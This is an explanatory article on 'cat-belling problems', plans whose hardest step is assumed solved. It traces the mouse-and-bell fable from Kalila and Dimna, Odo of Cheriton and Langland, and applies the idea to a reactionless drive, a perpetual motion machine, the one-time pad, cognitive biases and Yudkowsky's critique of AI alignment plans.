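# Cat-belling problems: plans that assume their hardest step is already solved, in engineering and AI safety

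## What is a cat-belling problem?

A hard step in a plan is one that nobody yet knows how to perform and without which the rest of the plan is useless. A cat-belling problem is a hard step that people tend to overlook or plan around. The name comes from a fable about mice who agree to hang a bell on a cat but cannot find a mouse to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), introduced the term in a 2026 essay.

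The pattern is far older than the term. An engineering project or an emergency plan can depend on an unsolved step as easily as a proposal for making AI safe can. People lose the money and time they put into the other steps, and a group that believes it already has a plan may also stop looking for one that would work.

### The fable and its history

The fable is not Aesop's, though most readers today meet it as his. In the Library of Congress' retelling, *Belling the Cat*, a very young mouse proposes the bell, the others rejoice, and an old mouse asks who will put it on. Yudkowsky quotes the same text as Aesop's original, but no ancient Greek or Roman source contains the fable, according to *Perry 613* (2008), a post on a blog about Latin fables. The post prints the version by Odo of Cheriton, an English preacher who lived from about 1185 to about 1247, according to Syracuse University Press,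 which published a translation of his 117 fables. Odo finished the collection in the late 1220s or early 1230s and meant it partly as a source guide for other preachers, according to the Hill Museum & Manuscript Library's catalogue entry, *Odo, of Cheriton, -1246. Fabulae*.

In Odo's short fable, the mice hold a council on how to protect themselves from the cat. A mouse whom Odo calls wise proposes tying a little bell to the cat's neck so that they can hear him wherever he goes. Everyone likes the plan. Then one mouse asks who will tie the bell. Another answers, "Certainly not I", and a third says it would not go so near the cat for the whole world.

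The wise mouse makes his proposal in the passive voice, *ligetur campanella*, "let a little bell be tied". As *Perry 613* points out, this allows him to put forward the solution without saying who will carry it out. The mouse who objects uses the same verb in the active voice when he asks *quis ligabit campanellam*, "who will tie the bell?" He asks only for the subject that the proposal left out, and adds no new fact about cats or bells.

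Odo's is the earliest known European version, but an older one survives from the Near East in *Kalila and Dimna*, a collection of animal stories that travelled from India through Persia. The German orientalist Theodor Nöldeke translated this version from Syriac and Arabic texts in *Die Erzählung vom Mäusekönig und seinen Ministern* (1879). The older Syriac translation dates from the 6th century and follows a lost Middle Persian text, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Kalila wa Demna i. Redactions and circulation*. The scene is therefore more than six hundred years older than Odo's version. Nöldeke thought a Persian author had added the chapter to the Indian material, partly because several characters have Persian names.

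In this version a mouse king asks three advisers how to end the fear of cats. The youngest proposes a bell for every cat. The second replies that even if the mice obtain the bells, somebody still has to hang them on the cats. He suggests instead that all the mice move to the desert for a year, so that the townspeople get rid of cats they no longer need. The third adviser rejects this because the desert would be hard on the mice and people would soon buy new cats once the mice came back.

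In his own plan, which needs no bell, the mice move into the house of a rich man who keeps one cat, and gnaw his clothes and carpets. When the man buys a second cat, they do more damage, and when he buys a third, they do as much damage as they can. Each time he gets rid of a cat, they do less. The townspeople conclude that cats cause the damage, and within six months no cat remains in the city.

The third adviser has found a bypass, a route to the goal that does not need the hard step. Paul Lunde, who translated the Arabic version for AramcoWorld, remarks that these mice solve their problem much more subtly than their western cousins. Nöldeke, however, thought the scheme improbable even for a fable. The episode is still useful because it shows that the mice's goal of safety from cats could be practical even though their plan to use a bell was not.

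### Nobody dares, or nobody can

"Who will bell the cat?" can be read in two ways. Perhaps some mouse could do it but none will take the risk, or perhaps no mouse is able to, however brave. The Carlson Fable Collection's *Belling the Cat* (2025), a catalogue entry for a children's edition, states the choice in nearly those terms and notes that the edition never raises it.

Imagining a volunteer helps distinguish a lack of courage from a lack of ability. If the mice lack only courage, a volunteer who accepts the danger gets the bell on. The cat may kill him afterward, but the bell will still warn the others. If the mice lack the ability, the volunteer dies without getting the bell on.

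Medieval English writers mostly took the story to be about courage. In *Piers Plowman*, an allegorical poem that William Langland revised in the late 1370s, the rats hang the bell on a collar, but none dares to fasten it on the cat, not for all the realm of France or England, in the translation in The Wicked Age's *The Parliament of the Rats and Mice*. A mouse then advises them to leave the cat alone, arguing that another cat would replace it and that the rats could not govern themselves without one. He thinks belling the cat is unwise, but he never says that a rat couldn't do it.

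Critics generally connect Langland's scene with the Good Parliament of 1376, in which the Commons accused royal officials of corruption. Thomas Brinton, Bishop of Rochester, told the same fable to an assembly of clergy while that parliament was sitting, probably on 18 May. He complained that everyone protested about misgovernment but nobody dared to speak plainly about the remedy, and he urged his listeners to be doers and not talkers.

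Brinton's sermon makes sense only if his listeners were able to act, and Parliament soon showed that action was possible by impeaching several officials. In the fable's terms, the cat was belled, but only for a few months. Later that year a great council reversed Parliament's measures, and Peter de la Mare, the Speaker of the Commons, was imprisoned before being pardoned. Some critics see him in Langland's eloquent rat.

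On the other reading, the mice have no way to bell the cat. The Wicked Age quotes a moral to this effect from one translation of Aesop: "It is easy to propose impossible remedies." Urging the mice to be brave or rewarding volunteers would not help, because they need to discover a way to bell the cat or find a plan that doesn't require it. Cat-belling problems in Yudkowsky's sense mainly fit this reading.

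In real cases, it can be hard to tell unwillingness from inability. In Yudkowsky's continuation of the fable, the cat kills any mouse within half a second, while fastening the collar takes about five seconds. Mice who refuse the job may look like cowards, but they are also reasonably judging that a mouse can't do it. An observer who sees only that nobody has volunteered can't tell whether the mice are unwilling or unable, and has to ask what would happen if one tried.

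### Yudkowsky's use of the fable

As a child, Yudkowsky learned from the story that the way to a goal often contains some especially difficult or impossible step, he writes in *Cat-Belling Problems* (mostly drafted in 2021, completed in 2026). Until somebody overcomes that step, "the rest of the plan is of no use". He adds that over the years he has seen people's minds "bounce off of, route around, or entirely fail to perceive" it.

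His essay opens with a spaceship drive that would have to violate conservation of momentum. A simpler example comes from a 1997 email he quotes, in which Carl Feynman recalls how his father, the physicist Richard Feynman, examined the plans for a machine meant to run a generator on heat drawn from the air. The inventors had built half of it, which worked as far as anyone could test it, and they wanted investors to pay for the rest.

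In the unbuilt half, father and son found a "heat exchanger" that would turn warm refrigerant and cool air into hot refrigerant and cold air. Heat does not flow from a cooler body to a warmer one unless something drives it, so the machine depended on a part that nobody could build. Carl Feynman describes the story as a childhood memory that he never checked, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how common such problems are.

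Yudkowsky wrote with AI in mind, and the debate often uses two terms from that field. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence raises the question of how people can check that a system is aligned if it is much better than they are at every kind of argument they might use to check it.

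One common proposal is to build more capable AI systems first and then have them solve alignment. Yudkowsky regards this as a cat-belling plan, meaning one that people adopt or act on as if its hard step were solved. He argues that developers can easily measure whether a system is becoming more capable, but nobody has publicly proposed a way to check whether its answers about alignment are honest or correct.

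He also thinks the AI case differs from the Feynman machine, which would have failed to run. The first half of the AI plan works, and he compares the plan to an aircraft that can take off but cannot land. If he is right, carrying out the rest of the plan without the hard step is worse than doing nothing, because it creates the danger that the hard step was supposed to remove. Many researchers disagree with him.

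Yudkowsky was already using this idea in arguments in 2021. On 5 September of that year, he had a long online conversation with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, about how difficult alignment is. Yudkowsky said that people who expect alignment to be fairly easy often have a particular procedure in mind but overlook a basic difficulty that blocks one of its steps. In conversation, he might therefore look for "a step that the other person doesn't realize is hard".

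Ngo answered that he was not confident in any particular procedure. He thought the problem could turn out to be anywhere within a broad range of difficulty, and that the evidence of the previous decade pointed towards the easier end. Someone who is only hopeful in this way has not skipped a step, because he has not yet proposed any. The charge of cat-belling applies once he, or someone who shares his hope, starts to act on a plan that assumes its hardest step is already solved.

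### Four conditions

Yudkowsky never gives a formal definition. He had meant to list the cat-belling problems in AI and explain what made each of them a big problem rather than a peripheral one, but he gave up on the explanation and posted the bare list. His examples and the history of the fable nevertheless suggest four conditions:

1. The plan needs the step. If the step fails, the plan fails, however well people do everything else.
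2. Nobody yet knows how to perform it under the conditions that the plan will meet.
3. The remaining work does not help to solve it.
4. People act as if it were solved.

The hard step in a cat-belling problem is necessary for the plan, but it may not be necessary for the goal. The mice needed someone to tie the bell only because they had chosen to use a bell, and the mouse king's third adviser avoided the difficulty by choosing something else. If the goal itself requires the step, no other plan can avoid it, and the criticism is much more serious. Critics who call a step necessary should therefore say whether they mean for the plan or for the goal.

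A step that nobody yet knows how to do may still be possible. Yudkowsky allows that some of these steps are only difficult, and that some may have an answer that removes the difficulty. A plan can therefore stop being a cat-belling plan, without any change to the plan itself, once someone discovers how to do the step.

The easiest condition to overlook is that the remaining work does not help with the hardest step. Langland's rats had a bell and a collar, but having them did not help the rats put them on the cat. In much ordinary research, the other work does help. A team that builds a small version of a machine often learns from it how to build the part it did not understand, so starting with the easy parts is sensible in that case.

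Sometimes there is no single hard step. Yudkowsky warns against demanding that an argument be too simple, and imagines the prosecution at the Scopes trial, a 1925 American case over the teaching of evolution, insisting on hearing at which birth a monkey produced a non-monkey. The transition was the sum of many small changes. Anyone who alleges a cat-belling problem should be able to name the hard step and explain why the rest of the work does not add up to it.

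The last condition is more about what planners do than what they believe. The members of a planning committee may all privately know that a step is unsolved, but if they set a completion date, pay for the other parts and drop the alternatives, they are acting as if it were solved. They could instead adopt a conditional plan, stating openly which unsolved step it depends on and what happens if that step fails. By this standard Odo's mice barely commit the error, because although they cheer the plan, they drop it when someone asks who will bell the cat, before they have done anything to carry it out.

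Three cases show where the boundaries lie. In the first, a crew sets out to cross an ocean in a small boat during the storm season. They may well drown, but the plan has no unsolved step, because sailors know how to do every part of the voyage and other crews have completed it. Critics of the plan should argue about the odds.

Suppose a city wants a rail tunnel under a river but cannot afford it. Engineers have dug many such tunnels and can estimate the price of this one. Lack of money is a serious but familiar obstacle, and the city knows where to look for more, so this is not a cat-belling problem. It becomes one if the price depends on a drilling method that has never worked in that kind of rock. A cost estimate can hide a hard step, so it is worth checking its assumptions.

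The third case is a cartoon by Sidney Harris, which Yudkowsky reproduces and credits to *American Scientist* for November–December 1977. Two scientists stand at a blackboard. Formulas fill the left and right sides, and between them one of the men has written "Then a miracle occurs". His colleague suggests he be more explicit in step two. He has written step three as though step two were finished, but the result depends on step two, nobody knows how to carry it out, and the formulas on either side do not help.

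The cartoon meets all four conditions, but its gap is easier to find than one in a real plan, because it is labelled as a gap and the colleague sees it at a glance. The inventors of the Feynman machine had labelled theirs "heat exchanger", and finding it took a careful reading of the whole set of plans.

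## Why does adding parts to a plan not remove its hard step?

When critics point out a missing step, planners often respond by adding to the plan. The additions may be good work, but they can leave that step as hard as before. Machines are the clearest examples, because anyone can use physics to add up what each part contributes.

### The reactionless drive

The spaceship drive in *Cat-Belling Problems* came from someone Yudkowsky calls Mr. L, a member of the Extropians mailing list, which Yudkowsky read as a teenager in the 1990s. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward, but Mr. L wanted a drive that would throw out nothing. His animation showed small masses circling clockwise inside a drum. They sped up at the top and slowed down at the bottom, so they moved faster on the right side than on the left. A faster mass presses harder on the wall as it turns, so Mr. L expected a net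 push to the right.

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but a simple example shows where the idea fails. Suppose a 1 kg ball moves at 5 m/s around the right half of the drum and at 2 m/s around the left half. Momentum is mass times velocity, so at the top of the drum, just after speeding up, the ball has a momentum of 5 kg·m/s to the right. Whenever the ball's momentum changes, the drum's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The table shows one lap, with motion to the right as positive.

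| Stage of the lap | Ball's momentum, before and after (kg·m/s) | Push on the drum (kg·m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up at the top | +2 to +5 | −3 |
| Turning through the right half | +5 to −5 | +10 |
| Slowing down at the bottom | −5 to −2 | −3 |
| Turning through the left half | −2 to +2 | −4 |
| Whole lap | +2 to +2 | 0 |

Mr. L counts only the two turns, which together push the drum by +6. But something fixed to the drum also has to speed the ball up at the top and slow its leftward motion at the bottom. Both times, the ball pushes the drum to the left, and these two pushes total −6, which cancels the +6.

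Other speeds give the same result. If the ball moves at *v* on the right and *u* on the left, the pushes on the drum for each kilogram of ball add up to 2*v* − 2*u* − 2(*v* − *u*), which is always zero. The ball ends each lap with the momentum it had at the start, so the drum has gained none.

When someone pointed out the cancellation, Mr. L replied that of course he knew. He had designed complicated "compensators" to stop the forces from cancelling exactly, and he had a spreadsheet that showed a net thrust. He would not share the spreadsheet because the compensators were the secret part of his design.

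Yudkowsky argues that we can know the spreadsheet contains an error without seeing it. Discover's *Giving Thanks to Conservation of Momentum* (2009) states the classical law that total momentum stays the same in any interaction between bodies. A compensator built from ordinary springs, levers and weights can only add more interactions of this kind. None of them changes the total momentum, so adding more of them can't change it either.

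For example, Mr. L might mount a heavy block on a rail inside the ship and let the block take the two leftward pushes instead of the drum. The drum would then gain +6 on every lap, but the block would gain −6 and slide left until it hit the end of the rail, where it would transfer the −6 back to the ship. If the block flew out of the back of the ship instead, the ship would accelerate, but only as an ordinary rocket that would soon run out of blocks.

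A spreadsheet can't provide evidence against conservation of momentum, because it works out the consequences of known physics, in which every interaction conserves momentum. An inventor could object that the law is only a generalization from experience, and Yudkowsky accepts that an experiment could in principle overturn it. A prototype hovering in mid-air, for example, would be evidence of an exception. Yudkowsky guesses that Mr. L kept complicating his design until a few bookkeeping errors gave him the answer he wanted, which would be a case of the optimizer's curse.

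Prototypes can mislead people too. In a NASA technical memorandum, Millis and Thomas explain that devices with oscillating masses can seem to produce thrust because of differences in friction. On a bench, for instance, a slow internal movement may leave the device in place while a sudden one makes it slip. The device creeps along by pushing against the bench, which a ship in space would not have. Millis and Thomas recommend that reviewers ask inventors for a minimal proof before corresponding further, such as a device that holds a pendulum platform steadily to one side. Internal forces alone could make the platform swing but could not hold it there.

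### The half that nobody had built

The perpetual motion machine that Carl Feynman remembers from his childhood involved a different law, the second law of thermodynamics. Under this law, total entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out energy is, can increase but never decrease. When heat enters or leaves a body, the body's entropy changes by the amount of heat divided by its absolute temperature.

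Suppose the machine's "heat exchanger" moved 1,000 joules of heat from air at 280 kelvin (7 °C) to refrigerant at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The air would lose about 3.57 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the refrigerant would gain only about 3.33. Total entropy would fall, so no heat exchanger can do this unaided.

The finished half of the machine could pass every test, because a generator that runs on hot refrigerant is ordinary technology. But the exchanger was in the unbuilt half, so those tests could not show where the hot refrigerant would come from. Investors who took the working half as a sign that the machine was half finished would have been badly misled.

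The inventors could have replaced the impossible exchanger with a heat pump, the device inside a refrigerator, which does move heat from a cooler body to a warmer one. But a heat pump needs power, and it would use at least as much as the generator could recover from the heat. The inventors would then have needed a source of free power to run the pump, which is what the machine itself was supposed to be.

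### Moving the difficulty

Replacing the exchanger with a heat pump would be moving the difficulty, which means replacing a hard step with another that is hard for the same reason. A well-known example from cryptography is the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if its users follow the rules.

To use it, the sender writes the message as a string of 0s and 1s and takes a secret key, a random string of the same length. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the matching digit of the message. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101, and the recipient uses the same key to flip those digits back. An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 learns only the length of the message, because each of the 16 possible four-digit messages would produce 1101 under one of the 16 equally likely keys.

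The difficulty with a one-time pad is getting the key to the recipient. Schneier (2009), in *The History of One-Time Pads and the Origins of SIGABA*, quotes the computer scientist Steve Bellovin, who points out that a one-megabyte file needs a one-megabyte key. The sender has to share that key securely, the recipient has to store it securely, and neither can ever reuse it. Soviet intelligence reused some keys in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of its spies' messages.

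Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, concludes that the one-time pad replaces the difficult problem of protecting messages with an equally difficult problem of distributing keys. Someone who can secretly deliver a megabyte of key could have delivered a megabyte message the same way. The American mathematician Claude Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so in general no cipher can provide it with a key shorter than the message.

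Schneier's conclusion holds for ordinary computer users, but the pad has one real advantage. People can deliver the key before they know what the message will be. A courier can carry a key to an embassy in March, and the ambassador can use it in an emergency in June when there is no time to send a courier. Bellovin mentions communication with high-value spies and the Moscow–Washington hotline as uses for the pad. In such cases, delivering the key is much easier than delivering the message, so the pad does solve part of the problem. Two strangers who want to exchange files over the internet have had no earlier chance to share a key.

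Most users needed a way to avoid sharing a new key as long as each message. According to Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography*, the field has developed by trying to design systems in which one key can encrypt many messages. A typical modern key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and it can protect a one-megabyte file, which is more than 30,000 times as long. The key that users have to share is now much shorter, but they still have to share it.

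Users of conventional ciphers gave up perfect secrecy in exchange for a shorter key. Bellovin describes these ciphers as "theoretically breakable, but practically strong", and one-time pads as the reverse. Conventional ciphers were enough for users who wanted privacy in practice, but anyone who insisted on perfect secrecy still needed the long key. Planners who bypass a hard step may therefore have to decide how much of the original goal they need.

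### Glowing paint and a sleeping cat

In Yudkowsky's continuation of the fable, the young mouse answers the old mouse's question about who will bell the cat by saying that an assembly will choose the best candidate. The young mouse thinks it is more important to design a bell that rings from every angle, even if the cat pushes itself along on its back.

The old mouse says he never expected the bell to be the hard part. No mouse can reach the cat's neck, or survive there long enough to fasten a collar, so any mouse the assembly chooses will fail. He asks the young mouse to name one mouse who could do the job. If the young mouse can, he will gladly believe that the assembly could find that mouse or a better one.

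The young mouse then describes his plan to coat the collar with glow-in-the-dark paint, so that the mice can still see it at night if the cat learns to walk without ringing the bell. This is a sensible improvement once the cat is wearing the collar, but it does not make the collar any easier to put on the cat. The young mouse is hurt, because he has spent months on the paint and published his results. He insists that nobody can judge the plan without hearing all of it.

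The old mouse concedes that some complex plan might make sense only as a whole. But he doubts that any mouse would invent one without first having a short idea about how to get past the cat's height and speed. A mouse who had such an idea could say what it was.

He reconsiders whether the mice could bell the cat while it slept. He does not know where the cat sleeps, or even whether it sleeps. It may sleep somewhere no mouse can reach, and it may wake during the attempt. But a sleeping cat might lie still with its head lowered, so that neither its height nor its speed would be an obstacle. The mice would then face new problems, not just the old one in another form.

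The dialogue suggests that planners test for progress by saying why the step is hard, then listing the problems that would remain if their proposal worked. They have made progress if none of those problems is hard for the original reason. The young mouse paints the collar, but somebody still has to put it on a tall, fast cat. Once the old mouse has found the sleeping place, the remaining problem is to approach a cat that is lying down.

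The old mouse's plan can pass this test and still fail if the cat sleeps on a high shelf. Applying the test also takes some knowledge of cats, because if the cat wakes at the first touch, its speed matters again and the old mouse has only moved the difficulty.

The test applies to the whole plan, so work that is useless in one plan can be useful in another. In one reader's continuation of the dialogue, the young mouse proposes dusting the passages with the paint so that the mice can follow the cat's glowing footprints to where it sleeps. The paint then helps with a problem the mice have to solve.

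### Which step breaks the rule?

The old mouse wants the young one to name the step that overcomes the difficulty. Commenters on *Cat-Belling Problems* disagreed about when a critic can fairly ask for this. One of them, cousin_it, suggested that the critic must first name an invariant, something that no allowed step can change, such as total momentum. Anyone who claims to have changed total momentum without an outside force should be able to say which step changed it.

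Cousin_it later explained the rule with two examples from mathematics. In one, Alice proves a theorem in 14 elementary steps, and Bob asks which of them deals with the essential difficulty. His question has no good answer, because each step only brings the proof a little closer to its conclusion.

In the second example, Alice claims to have proved that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Theorists have shown that a proof of this cannot be correct if all its steps would still hold when every computer could consult the same imaginary answer machine. Bob can therefore ask which of Alice's steps would fail if computers had such a machine.

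Another reader thought the rule too narrow because entropy is not an invariant. Entropy can rise, yet it makes sense to ask the designer of a perpetual motion machine exactly where it falls. This reader proposed a more general condition, in which the critic needs a rule for individual steps and an argument that no plan can reach the goal if all its steps obey the rule. A plan that does reach the goal must then break the rule somewhere, and the critic may ask where. This version is better because it covers both the drive and the heat exchanger.

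Cousin_it had also offered "there's no bell on the cat" as an invariant. A third reader asked what this would rule out, since a critic could say of any unsolved problem that it has not been solved yet. The objection is sound, because an invariant is useful here only if the critic can show that the allowed steps preserve it without assuming that the plan fails. Physicists can do this for momentum because they can examine each kind of interaction separately. The mice disagree about whether the cat would still have no bell after a mouse tried to fasten one, so the critic cannot assume it.

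A more informative rule is that any mouse who touches the cat for half a second dies. The mice have reasons to believe this claim about cats, and it helps them look for other plans. They could bypass the need for a mouse to go near the cat by building a trap that puts the bell on, or by persuading the cat's owners to do it. They could also look for exceptions to the rule, for example by drugging the cat's food. The reader who made these suggestions pointed out that the rule is only "a summary of costly observations" and not a law of nature.

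The shortest reply to the old mouse came from a reader who celebrated the belling of the cat while mourning "ten of the eleven Brave Companions". If the cat needs half a second to catch each mouse, ten mice can occupy it for the five seconds that the eleventh needs to fasten the collar. The cat still kills every mouse it catches, so the rule holds. The mistake was to assume that eleven mice together cannot do what no mouse can do alone. Yudkowsky congratulated the reader on fitting the key insight into one sentence. The mice would still have to reach the cat's neck, but its speed would no longer stop them if ten were brave enough to die.

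The usual argument from conservation of momentum assumes that space is flat, and that assumption can be challenged. Another reader pointed to work in general relativity on bodies that could shift their position in curved spacetime by changing shape, without throwing anything out. The effect would be useless far from any large mass. But unlike Mr. L, people who defend this idea can say which step of the usual argument fails. In curved space, local conservation of momentum does not always lead to a rule about the motion of a whole body.

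Critics of plans to align a superintelligence do not have a rule as exact as these. Yudkowsky asks what human judges need in order to judge debates between AI systems, and he compares this to looking for the part of a perpetual motion machine that breaks the rules. One reader found it intuitively compelling that every alignment plan must face some hard part, but noted that nobody has stated the argument nearly as precisely as the laws of thermodynamics. Until someone does, the argument is closer to the mice's rule about the cat than to conservation of momentum, and critics who rely on it should allow for possible exceptions.

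## Why do such plans look reasonable?

Most of a cat-belling plan is usually sound, so people who judge the plan by its typical step will overrate it. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails. Nine steps each have a 95% chance of success, and the hard step has a 5% chance. The average chance of success per step is 86%, but the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 3%.

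The table compares two ways to improve this plan.

| Plan | Each easier step | Hard step | Average step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 95% | 5% | 86% | 3% |
| Nine easier steps perfected | 100% | 5% | 90.5% | 5% |
| Hard step improved | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 32% |

Both improvements raise the steps' average chance of success to 90.5%, but the plan is about six times as likely to succeed with the hard step improved as with the other nine perfected. A team could spend years perfecting the nine easier steps and raise the plan's chance of success by less than two percentage points.

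Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, but real steps often aren't. If one skilled team does all the work, its early successes are a reason to expect later ones, and the plan's true chance of success is higher than the product. But it can't be higher than the hard step's 5%, because the plan succeeds only if that step does. That limit would rise if the other work taught the team how to perform the hard step, but in a cat-belling problem it does not. The 5% is also only a guess when nobody knows how to perform the step, and for the heat exchanger in the Feynman machine the right figure was zero.

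### Judging a chain of steps

People who haven't multiplied together the chances of a plan's steps must judge the whole plan by feel, and they tend to judge it too favourably. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that people judge the chance of a series to be too close to the chance of each event in it, so they overestimate the chance that every event will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

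For example, a player might choose between betting on a coin toss and betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which nine marbles out of ten are red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of drawing seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the coin is slightly better. Someone whose estimate of this chance stays too close to 90% will choose the bag.

The same bias would make a long plan look safer than it is, even if none of its steps were hard. If ten steps each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%, but a planner who keeps thinking of the 5% will underestimate it.

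Bar-Hillel's result applies better to the nine easier steps than to the tenth. It can explain why people overestimate the chance that all nine succeed, which is only 63%. But each series in her experiment repeated the same kind of event, so the experiment does not show that people would overlook a single step labeled "5%". They are more likely to overlook a step if they wrongly believe they understand how it works.

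### Knowing what a part is for

People often believe they understand how something works in much more detail than they can explain. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that tested whether they knew the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation before rating their understanding again.

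People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Using data from two of the original studies, other researchers later calculated that the drop was about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, so the illusion is more than a general tendency to overrate oneself.

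Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, repeated the test in three experiments with 831 people in total. Each person in the main groups rated six items before and after explaining one of them. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table shows how far the average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

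| Experiment | Item that people explained | Items they did not explain | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The effect is real but smaller than the original studies suggested, and part of it comes from rating the same items twice. In the second experiment, people who only copied out text lowered their ratings about half as much as people who explained something.

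Surprisingly, trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood helicopters. Perhaps explaining something reveals a gap in that piece of knowledge and also makes people more modest in general. If so, planners who have to explain one step of their plan may lose some confidence in all of it without learning which step is missing.

Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, also found that the drop in ratings spread to items people had not explained, and that some of the drop lasted a week. Wilson discusses a rival explanation, regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low first ratings move towards the average the second time. This can't easily account for the whole effect, because it would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, leaving the average about the same.

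*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes one suggested cause of the illusion, which is that people can confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce that result. Investors who saw "heat exchanger" on the plans for the Feynman machine knew that the part would supply hot refrigerant, and they could easily have mistaken this for knowing how it would do so.

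Training does not remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Some psychologists suspect that people overrate their knowledge of whatever they think they ought to know, which would be a particular danger for the person in charge of a plan. The evidence is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor found such an effect in earlier work on social and historical topics, but not directly in their 2024 experiment with 255 students.

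All these experiments used things that already exist or happen, such as zippers and snow. People who overrate their understanding of a zipper are right that zippers work, and somebody else could explain how. The experiments did not test whether people would also overlook a step that nobody can perform. We can reasonably infer that they would, because a planner who can't tell when his own understanding is shallow is unlikely to notice when everyone else's is too.

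### Choosing the best-looking design

Planners often compare several designs before choosing one, and the comparison can make the winner look better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

Suppose a team estimates the value of ten worthless designs and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are too high as often as they are too low, and their errors have a standard deviation of one unit. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures, which show that the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 units for three worthless designs and 1.54 units for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 units for 100 designs.

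This happens because every extra design adds another chance of a large overestimate. A single estimate has about a 16% chance of being more than one unit too high. Among ten estimates, the chance that at least one is that much too high is 82%, and the team will pick the highest one.

The effect can occur even when the designs have value and some are better than others, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows. The team chooses the design with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best design, while the chosen design's true value is no higher. The team therefore overestimates its choice by at least as much as it overestimates the truly best design. If the estimates are fair, the overestimate of the truly best design averages zero, so the overestimate of the chosen design averages zero or more.

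The curse is weaker when the designs differ clearly in quality, because the best design then usually wins on merit. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures, the average disappointment with three designs whose true values are one unit apart is 0.54 units, not the 0.22 first printed. It falls to 0.07 when the designs are three units apart.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the team may still be choosing well. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the design with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the mistake is to believe that estimate.

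Errors of unequal size are more dangerous because they can also affect which design the team chooses. Suppose the team compares ten simple designs with ten complicated ones, and all twenty are worthless. The errors in its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of one unit for the simple designs and three for the complicated ones. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 units among the simple designs and about 4.6 among the complicated ones. The team will usually choose a complicated design, only because it knows less about those designs.

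In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky argues that complicated designs have larger errors, and that elaborating a design is a classic way for people to persuade themselves that they have solved a very hard step. The inventor of the reactionless drive posted a graph of its net force that was mostly zero, with several positive spikes. Those spikes would be the bookkeeping errors that Yudkowsky suspects.

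Yudkowsky offers no measurements, but a simple argument supports his claim. If each part of a design adds an independent error of the same size to the estimate, the estimate for a design with four times as many parts will typically be off by twice as much. The argument fails when engineers can check the whole design accurately. He accepts this and gives it as a reason why not every complicated nuclear reactor has melted down.

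He also warns that people can turn the curse into "an invincible argument against any slightly complicated scheme". He gives the example of effective altruists (people who try to do good as efficiently as possible) who were content to buy mosquito nets and assumed that any more complicated plan to help humanity must contain a fatal error. The curse is a reason to lower an estimate, but it can't show that a particular plan is wrong. How far to lower the estimate depends on how many designs the planners tried and how well they could check them.

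The optimizer's curse also explains less about cat-belling plans than it may seem to. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share an error. For example, several strategies for a research project may all depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work. If that guess is too high, every strategy looks too good by a similar amount, and choosing among them adds little to the error. Similarly, ten ways to decorate the collar all depend on a mouse being able to put it on the cat, so the mice would overrate the plan even if they had considered only one collar.

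Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the team had reason to expect before the analysis. For a reactionless drive, that expectation comes from conservation of momentum. Ben-Haim asks where the starting expectations should come from in other cases. Planners facing a new kind of problem may have no good answer, and they may then give the estimate too much weight.

### Progress on the easy parts

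Visible progress on an easier step can make such a plan look reasonable. At the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, most of the mice have gathered around the young mouse to hear about glow-in-the-dark paint. Finding a supplier that mice can afford is an interesting challenge, and he has already made impressive progress on it. The old mouse is thinking about where the cat sleeps and has nothing to show them.

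Ordinary progress reports can have the same effect. In the ten-step plan, a team that has finished the nine easier steps can truthfully report that it has completed 90% of the steps, even though the plan's chance of success has only risen from 3% to 5%.

Annie Duke, an American writer on decision-making, argues that easy tasks give people only "the illusion of progress" because people already knew they could do them. She borrows the image of a team that builds a pedestal before finding out whether it can train a monkey to perform on it. She adds that the money and time a team has spent make it harder to give up when the hard step turns out to be impossible. Her argument is plausible, but she supports it with examples rather than experiments.

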